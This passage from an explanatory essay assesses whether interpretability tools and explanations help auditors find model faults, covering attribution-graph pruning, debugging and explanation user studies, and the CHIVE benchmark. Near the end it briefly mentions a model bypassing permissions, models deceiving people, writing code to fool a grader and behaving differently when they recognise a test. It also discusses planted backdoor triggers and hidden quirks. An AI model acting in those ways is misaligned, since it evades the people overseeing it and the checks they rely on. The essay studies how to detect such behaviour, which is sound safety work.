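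Human readers have a similar problem. Someone who has read the published analysis may look in the next model for the "name mover" heads it describes, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. If they find some, their agreement with the original experts comes partly from having read the analysis.

The same paper also evaluates expert groupings without using anyone's explanation as the key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped every pair of heads in five of the six analyses and used the size of the change as a distance. For each head, a standard measure called the silhouette score compares $a$, its average distance to the other heads in its group, with $b$, its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

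$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means a head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group.

On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The experts beat the agent's average on all five tasks, so their groups reflect something about how the heads behave. But their scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.21, which means many heads were nearly as close to another group as to their own. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three tasks, though this comparison favors the agent because it had 15 attempts at each task and the experts had one published answer.

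## What do inspection tools keep their users from noticing?

The experts in those tests were judging features and attention heads they could see. An auditor can also go wrong by missing something that the tool ranked low, cut from the display or could not represent. Attribution graphs can hide information in all three ways, and their developers have published enough detail to work out what is missing.

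### What a pruning threshold removes

Before drawing a graph, the software scores how much each feature influenced the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the calculation. They remove negative signs from the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the combined strength of all its paths to the output. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are in

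$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on.

In a Dallas graph with only three features and invented weights, the output "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.4 directly from "Texas". "Say Austin" gets half its input from "Texas" and half from "say a capital". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, that of "say Austin" is 0.6, and that of "say a capital" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. These are about 44%, 38% and 19% of the total.

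The software keeps features in order of influence, starting with the most influential, until their share of the total influence reaches the threshold. At 0.4 it keeps only "Texas", and at 0.7 it adds "say Austin". Neither graph includes "say a capital", so neither can show why the model named a capital rather than, for example, a governor.

In the study by Patel and colleagues, graphs had 40 to 80 nodes at a threshold of 0.4 and, on different prompts, about 585 at 0.7. Suppose one graph had 60 nodes at the lower threshold and 585 at the higher one. The first 60 would share 40% of the influence, or about 0.67% each. The other 525 would share 30%, or about 0.057% each, roughly a twelfth as much. Although each of these looks negligible alone, a mechanism spread over 100 of them would have 5.7% of the influence, more than eight average nodes in the small graph combined, and the small graph would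 show none of it.

Pruning also tends to remove the causes of unlikely outputs. When a graph covers several candidate next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues weight each one by its probability. A feature that supplies half the input to a token with a 2% chance scores 0.01, while a feature that supplies only a fiftieth of the input to a token with a 60% chance scores 0.012. This weighting is sensible for explaining what the model usually says, but an auditor may care more about the token with the 2% chance. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's computation can reproduce its most likely next tokens. That is encouraging for small graphs, but it gives no assurance about rare outputs.

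Other causes score low because the method doesn't count the way they act. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts introduces a "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with "(N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the method's graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing the model's attention, which the method takes as given.

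A threshold of 0.7 does not mean that the graph explains 70% of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues measure that with a separate completeness score, which is roughly the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. For another acronym prompt, they report:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
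| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.7, this graph has 27 nodes, while Patel and colleagues' graphs had about 585. The models, prompts and transcoders all differed. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders whose features can act on many later layers at once, which shortens chains of similar features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, these transcoders replaced a chain of seven steps with features in the first layer. The graph became easier to read, but it no longer showed that Copenhagen and Denmark features may have been reinforcing each other along the chain. So an auditor can't tell from the threshold alone how much a graph omits.

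Heavy pruning can leave the important step in place. At a threshold of 0.4, Patel and colleagues' software missed the intermediate state or country on three of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, but two of those three graphs still contained it. These were short prompts with a strong, well-known mechanism, and the researchers knew what to look for, so the result gives little idea of how often pruning removes a cause that nobody expects.

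### What is missing at every threshold

Even a graph that kept every node would leave out some of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model picked out 1945. The researchers report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

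The usual steering experiments hold attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they can't expose what the graphs miss as a result. An auditor could therefore get a tidy graph and a successful steering test and still have no explanation of the step she cared about.

Error nodes at least show researchers where the tool fails to explain the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused. The researchers could tell that they were unable to trace the source of the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

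Nothing marks the inactive features that help explain a model's answer. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a name is familiar. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the answer, it may make one up, partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and the researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". To make that comparison, they already had to suspect that the name's familiarity mattered.

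### Programmers with a ranked list

A tool can also keep a cause on the screen and put it far down a list. Software engineers have tested what people do with such lists. In 2011, Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave graduate students a list of program statements ranked by a method called Tarantula. It compares test runs that failed with runs that passed:

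$$\text{suspiciousness}(s) = \frac{f(s)/F}{f(s)/F + p(s)/P}$$

Here $f(s)$ is the number of the $F$ failing runs that executed statement $s$, and $p(s)$ is the number of the $P$ passing runs that did. A statement that ran in both of two failing runs and in two of eight passing runs scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The list includes only statements that ran, so it can't include a line the programmer forgot to write.

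In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. In a Tetris game, square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. In NanoXML, a program that reads structured text, a closing tag failed to match its opening tag. One group had the list for Tetris and the other for NanoXML. Students with the list averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris, against 14:14 without it. On NanoXML, the averages were 20:16 with the list and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

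The ten students who fixed both bugs did fix the Tetris bug faster with the list (8:51, against 14:28 without it). Parnin and Orso call these students experts but selected them by their results, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that grouped students by experience in advance. The list also seemed to help students avoid a false fix. Several students without it stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by changing the rotation code, which left the real fault in place, but nobody who used the list did that.

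Students rarely followed the ranking. In 37% of their moves they jumped more than one position, skipping ten positions on average, and each student changed direction about ten times. Many said that they scanned the list for a statement that might confirm their idea of the cause, or skipped statements that looked irrelevant. Only the weakest students went through the list almost entirely in order. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty statement from 7th to 35th place for Tetris and from 83rd to 16th for NanoXML. The move made no significant difference, perhaps because students skipped around the list. Four students made up for the lower rank in Tetris by using a higher-ranked statement in the same function.

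Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have recognised the fault and been checking it, but ten minutes is a long time to spend checking in a half-hour task.

In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues objected that an earlier study, which gave students two bugs in small programs, was a poor test. They also criticised a study by Xie and colleagues, which had used tiny programs and concluded that automated debugging tools might slightly weaken programmers' ability to find faults. Xia and colleagues recruited 36 professionals and used 16 real bugs from four larger projects. Some developers got a ranked list with the fault in the top five places, others got one with the fault in places six to ten, and the rest got no list.

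| List | Bugs fixed | Average minutes per fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in places 1 to 5 | 98% | 11 |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 |
| None | 77% | 26 |

This is good evidence that a list can help when the fault is near the top. But the lists were simulated: each had only ten entries, always included the fault, and filled the other places with random statements that had run during the test. A real tool's top ten might not include the fault. NanoXML's, for example, was ranked 83rd. The wrong entries in a real list are also suspicious for some reason, which may make them harder to dismiss than random ones.

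These developers did follow the ranking at first. At least 18 of the 24 who had a list checked the first five statements in order, although nothing on the screen marked the fifth place as special. Eight continued in order to the sixth, and three to the eighth. After that, they picked statements at random or stopped trusting the tool. The two studies' findings on order may differ partly because one list was short and the other long, but in both, people gave up on the list after it disappointed them.

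Xia and colleagues agree that pointing to a line doesn't explain what is wrong with it. In one bug, the program divided a whole number by two and lost the remainder. All three developers without a list of suspect lines failed to fix it, though one of them suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of many calculations caused it. All three whose list had the fault near the top fixed it. One described pausing the program at the line and seeing that the result was a whole number. The list had narrowed the search, but the developer recognised the fault from the value. By inference, an auditor may open the right feature and move on without noticing the fault, since a feature page gives her less to recognise it by than a line of code does.

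### Cues that nobody suspects

The programmers in these experiments at least knew that something was wrong. When a model passes its tests for a bad reason, the auditor has no failure to investigate. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

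The researchers built models that wrongly relied on particular cues. For one model, which estimated bone age, they put a hospital tag on every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time.

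The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that mattered to a prediction. Concept activation scores the importance of a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

When an image contained the tag, attribution maps from the faulty bone-age model highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical, these maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag. But maps from a sound model that ignored the tag scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the sound model relied on it. When an image had no tag, the maps could not show the faulty model's reliance on it, and an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose images that contain it. A model's reliance on blur was hard to detect even for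 an auditor looking for it.

On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods still produced rather different maps for the faulty and sound models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different explanations detect them. However, a person may not be able to interpret a difference that a calculation can detect. An auditor also usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

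The user study is more direct evidence. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and not others. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
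|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people using concept activation did so with one. The researchers conclude that the methods were ineffective for unsuspected cues, which slightly overstates the result for two of them. Even without a warning, people with attribution maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, so something may have made them uneasy. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying a model. The medians are also a crude measure, since people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

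Concept activation probably did best because it gives a cue a name and a score. This also limits it to cues that someone has already thought of.

These were image classifiers, but the same difficulty should arise with a language model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the auditor's prompts don't contain the phrase, features that respond to it will be inactive, and an attribution graph will omit them at every threshold.

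### A gorilla in the data

A user's own question can further limit what they notice. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. One group was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and to report anything else it could conclude. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

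Five of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26%), compared with nine of the 14 without (64%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio. Those students were about 2.4 times as likely to find it.

The result was statistically significant (P = 0.034), but 33 students is a small sample. Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They found the data about six times more likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should end up about 86% sure of the effect. If the analysis also allows for hypotheses helping people notice the gorilla, the ratio falls to three.

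Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that nobody can look at data without a hypothesis, even if it is only a vague expectation. They compared every tool to a fishing net, whose design determines what it can catch. They also thought the gorilla was a poor stand-in for a discovery because it had no bearing on the health data. They cited a study in which 83% of expert radiologists missed a gorilla inserted into lung scans, though it was 48 times the size of the nodules they were looking for. Felin and colleagues suggested that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

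Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that this stretches the word "hypothesis" to cover all thought. They use the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, and they accept that people need background knowledge to recognise a surprise. They added that the gorilla was only a way to record whether students had plotted the data.

That last point limits what the experiment can show. The radiologists had the gorilla in front of them, but most of the students who missed it had probably never made the plot, and they could answer their questions without it. An auditor is most like those students when she can answer her question from one feature page and so never opens the rest of the graph.

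Users of inspection tools seem to need both open browsing and specific hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues value their graphs for "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis", and a reader can browse one without a theory to test. But the developers chose to leave out inactive features and the causes of attention, so browsing will miss both. To add an inactive feature, a reader needs a hypothesis about which one. An auditor who tests only her own idea, though, may miss other things the graph shows.

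### One page at a time

A tool may contain all the evidence but show only part of it at a time. In the interface for attribution graphs, clicking a node replaces the current feature page with that node's page. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether five features labeled "Texas" respond to the same thing. To see all ten pairs back to back, she has to switch pages at least ten times, each time comparing the page on the screen with one she remembers. If the interface showed all five pages side by side, she could compare them by looking from one to another.

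Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, makes a similar argument about analysing data through a chatbot, where each reply pushes earlier charts off the screen. The name comes from work by Woods in 1984 on control-room displays, which showed operators small parts of a large system. Reddy proposes a simple formula for overload:

$$O = \max(0,\; m - v - W)$$

The overload is $m - v - W$, where $m$ is the number of items a task needs, $v$ is the number visible, and $W$ is the number a person can hold in mind, which Reddy puts at about four. If a task needs eight items and the chat shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If the screen shows four, the overload is zero. Reddy expects overload to make people rely more on their first idea and overlook changes.

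The formula is a proposal, and Reddy calls the figures illustrative. It treats a chart and a filter setting as equal burdens, and it implies that hiding an item does no harm until memory is full. It also leaves out the time spent switching, which would matter under information foraging theory even for someone with a perfect memory. An experimenter could test the formula by showing auditors the same feature pages either one at a time or side by side, and counting how often they notice that one of the five "Texas" features responds to something else.

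Showing more items may still not be enough, because the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed often used only one display when all three were on the screen.

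## Do inspection tools help people find faults they would otherwise miss?

A tool that hides some causes may still be worth using if people find more faults with it than without it. This difference is the tool's uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{fault found} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{fault found} \mid \text{no tool})$$

Suppose 14 of 20 auditors find a planted fault with a new tool. If 13 of 20 others find it just by reading the model's answers, the uplift is five percentage points, which could easily be chance. If only four of them find it, the uplift is 50 points. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without the second group. That group needs the same time as the first and everything an auditor would use if the new tool didn't exist. Both groups should also inspect some sound models, because an auditor who calls every model faulty will never miss a fault.

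In a comparison of this kind, the short ranked lists that Xia and colleagues gave programmers improved results by 21 points when the fault was near the top.

### What a rating of 4.5 establishes

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding the SAE features that match a concept. A user types a word such as "plant", and the system suggests which layer of the model to search and maps the features there. The user can then test a feature on new text or steer it. A chart for each feature compares how strongly various texts activate it with how well they match its label. In a demonstration, a user used this chart to find a text in which a feature labelled as being about plants had activated on "plant" meaning a factory.

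Twelve computer science students tried the system. All had taken part in language model research, and three had experience with explainability research. After a 20-minute introduction, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They rated ten statements about the system out of 5. The average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy it was to learn, to 4.67, for whether they would use it again.

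The ratings are good evidence that people who already know about SAEs can learn the system quickly and like it. But Li and colleagues don't report how many students chose a suitable feature or how long they took, and nobody did the task without ConceptViz. The students might have found the same features on an ordinary website. The system's developers had also just taught them, which may have made them reluctant to give low ratings.

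The factory example suggests a better test. An experimenter could give people a set of features, some with wrong labels, show the chart to only half of the people, and count how many wrong labels each group catches.

### Do people know which explanations help them?

Ratings might be an acceptable substitute if people could tell which explanations were useful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated whether people had high incomes, first without explanations and then with them. Half the outputs were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer. In one version they predicted outputs for new inputs, and in the other they predicted the output after an edit to an input they could see.

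Two of the five methods produced a clear gain in at least one comparison. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20). An explanation based on a similar stored example raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points (1 to 18). These two gains are modest evidence, because the researchers made 20 comparisons by grouping the same answers in two ways, and about one would look significant by chance. Practice could also have contributed, since no group repeated the test without explanations, though most of the other changes were small.

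Students also rated the explanations on a seven-point scale. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points, so any relationship is too small to make ratings a reliable guide. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but gave no clear gain in accuracy.

Predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested both by asking people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. However, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, a harm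 that a study measuring only prediction would have missed. Both models made such mistakes, predicting prices of $1.19 million and $1.10 million for an apartment worth $649,000.

Casper and colleagues tested something closer to an auditor's task in 2023. They planted triggers in image classifiers, such as a small patch that forces a particular answer, and asked people to identify the triggers from images that inspection tools had synthesised. People chose from a fixed list, so their success rate can be compared with the rate expected from guessing. This baseline favours the tools, since an auditor without them could do more than guess.

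### When more explanation makes a fault harder to see

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model with an obvious fault. It predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

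The researchers showed 83 laypeople eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little else. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and the results of similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed what the model relied on.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

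The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows that satisfaction can rise while fewer people notice a fault. They designed the extra displays to distract, so the result doesn't show that ordinary explanations hide discrimination. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly notes that a person may trust an AI more after seeing an explanation, without understanding how the AI works.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other four groups also saw text supporting or examining them.

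| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | n/a |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75% | 54% | 57% |

People most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, and they accepted the most wrong answers when they had it. The increase over no explanation was only four points, on about 100 judgements per group, so it may be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, the full reasoning text, which people rated least helpful, raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. This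 gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments (60%).

All these explanations were text written by a language model, and such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The study therefore provides better evidence about the value of ratings than about tools that read a model's activations.

### How CHIVE builds a test with known answers

A larger test of activation-reading tools used AI agents instead of people. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026 by Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong and two colleagues, introduces the CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) system. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in a language model and then edits the prompt to test what causes it.

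In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The call randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers with the function's original input names, "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

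CHIVE works in four steps. First, it collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Next, an investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question for recognising it. Then an agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers after each edit, and another model applies the same question to every answer. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported cases.

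Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. They count the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit made the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as false if the difference was 15 points or less. They leave out edits with effects in between.

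This gap protects the labels from chance. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. An edit with no effect would almost never appear to move the rate by 50 points. The false claims are also plausible ones, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

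The researchers then removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when they repeated the edit. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained.

### Three tools and no uplift

The test asks whether an agent can predict the effect of an edit without running it. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

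- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activation at each chosen word or word piece.
- An SAE lists the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with their labels.

The agent couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, since either would have come close to running the experiment.

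Each score below is the chance that an agent assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

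No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they tried a second target model, allowed more tool calls, or showed more of the activations. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the NLA, so they had little reason to want this result.

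### Why the tools didn't help

The agents took some account of the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall accuracy fell by about two points.

Each true claim is that something in the prompt causes a behaviour. The tools' output usually described both the thing and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. In a set of 479 true claims, a judge model found an NLA description that stated the link for only three (0.6%). Checking the description of every word in the transcripts, including those the agent hadn't selected, raised the share to 1.2%.

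Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hints contained some information. But adding them to the agent's prediction from the transcript raised the prediction's score by just 0.001, which suggests the agent could already get nearly all of that information by reading the transcript.

In one of the researchers' examples, a plausible description misled the agent. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel because it was famous, and lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Gemma stopped looking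 up xqc when the default was changed.

In another example, the NLA helped the agent judge a claim about Gemma. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that generate text and models that don't, so the agent correctly doubted that the addition would help.

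The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an auditor can uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a trained-in quirk often shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but appear nowhere in the prompt. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the hard part was picking it out from everything else there. These tools may therefore be more useful for finding something out of place than for deciding which of several visible causes mattered.

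### Could the tools still suggest what to test?

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which people can then check by other means. Such a source would be valuable to an auditor who has fixed on one idea. But testing this defence also requires comparing the tool's hypotheses with those the auditor could have thought of without it.

Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and usually 100% of the time.

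The test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the details they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. Still, the test suggests that someone could have guessed the tools' best-known discoveries from the behaviour alone. It doesn't cover other uses of the tools, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for odd activations that nobody had thought to investigate.

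### Agents instead of people

How much a tool helps depends on what the user can do without it. An AI agent can read a long transcript carefully and may know a lot about programming, so it can already do well without the tool. A person who gets less from the transcript has more to gain from the tool, but may also cope less well with thousands of words of its output, as Gemini apparently did. We can't tell from CHIVE which effect would be larger.

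Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a study of tests where a language model stands in for a person and uses explanations to predict a text classifier's output. On several datasets, the stand-in matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations changed its predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues suspect that the stand-ins mostly solved the classification task themselves. When they hid the category names to prevent this, the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed the names.

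A finding of no uplift could therefore reflect both what the tools provide and how language models use evidence. This is less of a worry for CHIVE than for some other tests, since the tools did change a fair number of answers. It would still be worth giving a sample of the 1,294 claims to interpretability researchers, half of them with a tool and half without.

### What the result means for system cards

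AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it underwent. Anthropic often uses activation-reading tools in its system cards. A blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?* quotes recent examples, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

This describes what the model believed and doesn't mention an edit to the prompt. But it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it thought bypassing them was illegitimate. That is a claim about cause, and CHIVE found that the tools did not improve an agent's ability to judge such claims. Researchers who read the activations after a model has deceived someone may also mistake a representation of that past deception for an intention to deceive.

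Most case studies in system cards don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. A tool's output may reveal something new or repeat what the model had already written. Agreement with the transcript can be worth reporting, but readers can't judge how much the tool added unless the authors separate it from new findings. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

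They also point out that the tools may work better in this use than in their test. Most of the CHIVE behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent its actions more clearly. System cards also tend to discuss cases where a tool's output was unusually specific, and these may be more informative than the average case.

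Samuel Marks, who supervised the project behind *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently wrote a comment under a forum copy of the post describing where the tools have the best chance of helping. Suppose a model refrains from harming someone in a safety test, and researchers want to know whether it did so because it recognised the test. They could make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person is very hard to build. Reading the activations might then be the only practical source of evidence. Marks still considered CHIVE a fair test in which the tools might have helped, and he became less confident in them as a result.

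Inspection tools are most needed in cases where researchers have no known faults to check the results against. Researchers can still test whether a tool changes auditors' minds. One group of auditors could read only the transcripts behind a system card while another group also saw the tool's output, and both would write down their conclusions before reading the published ones. If the two groups reached the same conclusions with the same confidence, the tool would have added little. If they differed, researchers would still have to work out which group was right.

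## Which changes to tools and working habits reduce misreading?

A chatbot that explained what a chart couldn't show and a short list of possible explanations for a bug have both done well in experiments. In both cases, the researchers knew in advance what people were likely to get wrong. Auditors usually have nobody to prepare such help, so they need remedies that work when no one knows the answer.

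### Letting people change the model

An auditor who can only look at a model has to guess which of the things she sees caused its output. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed what specialists do when they can also intervene by steering the model. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering, thought aloud while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words in the picture caused CLIP to mistake a banana for a zebra. In the other, it mistook a female doctor for a nurse.

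The tool split CLIP's activations into SAE features and ranked them by attribution:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $y$ is the model's score for a label. Participants first worked with the ranking, the features' descriptions and some example images. They then got a slider $m$, running from −1 to 1, that rescaled any feature they chose:

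$$a'_j = a_j(1 + m)$$

At −1 the feature is off, and at +1 its activation doubles. In the researchers' example, switching off a feature labelled "woman" cut "nurse" from 53% to 5% and raised "doctor" from 42% to 85%.

All eight participants reasoned from association when they had only attributions, but with the slider, all of them completed at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis before testing. Their reasons for trusting the tool changed too. At first, the two who expressed strong trust said the explanations looked plausible. Afterwards, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded. Five also pointed out, without prompting, that their tests had limits.

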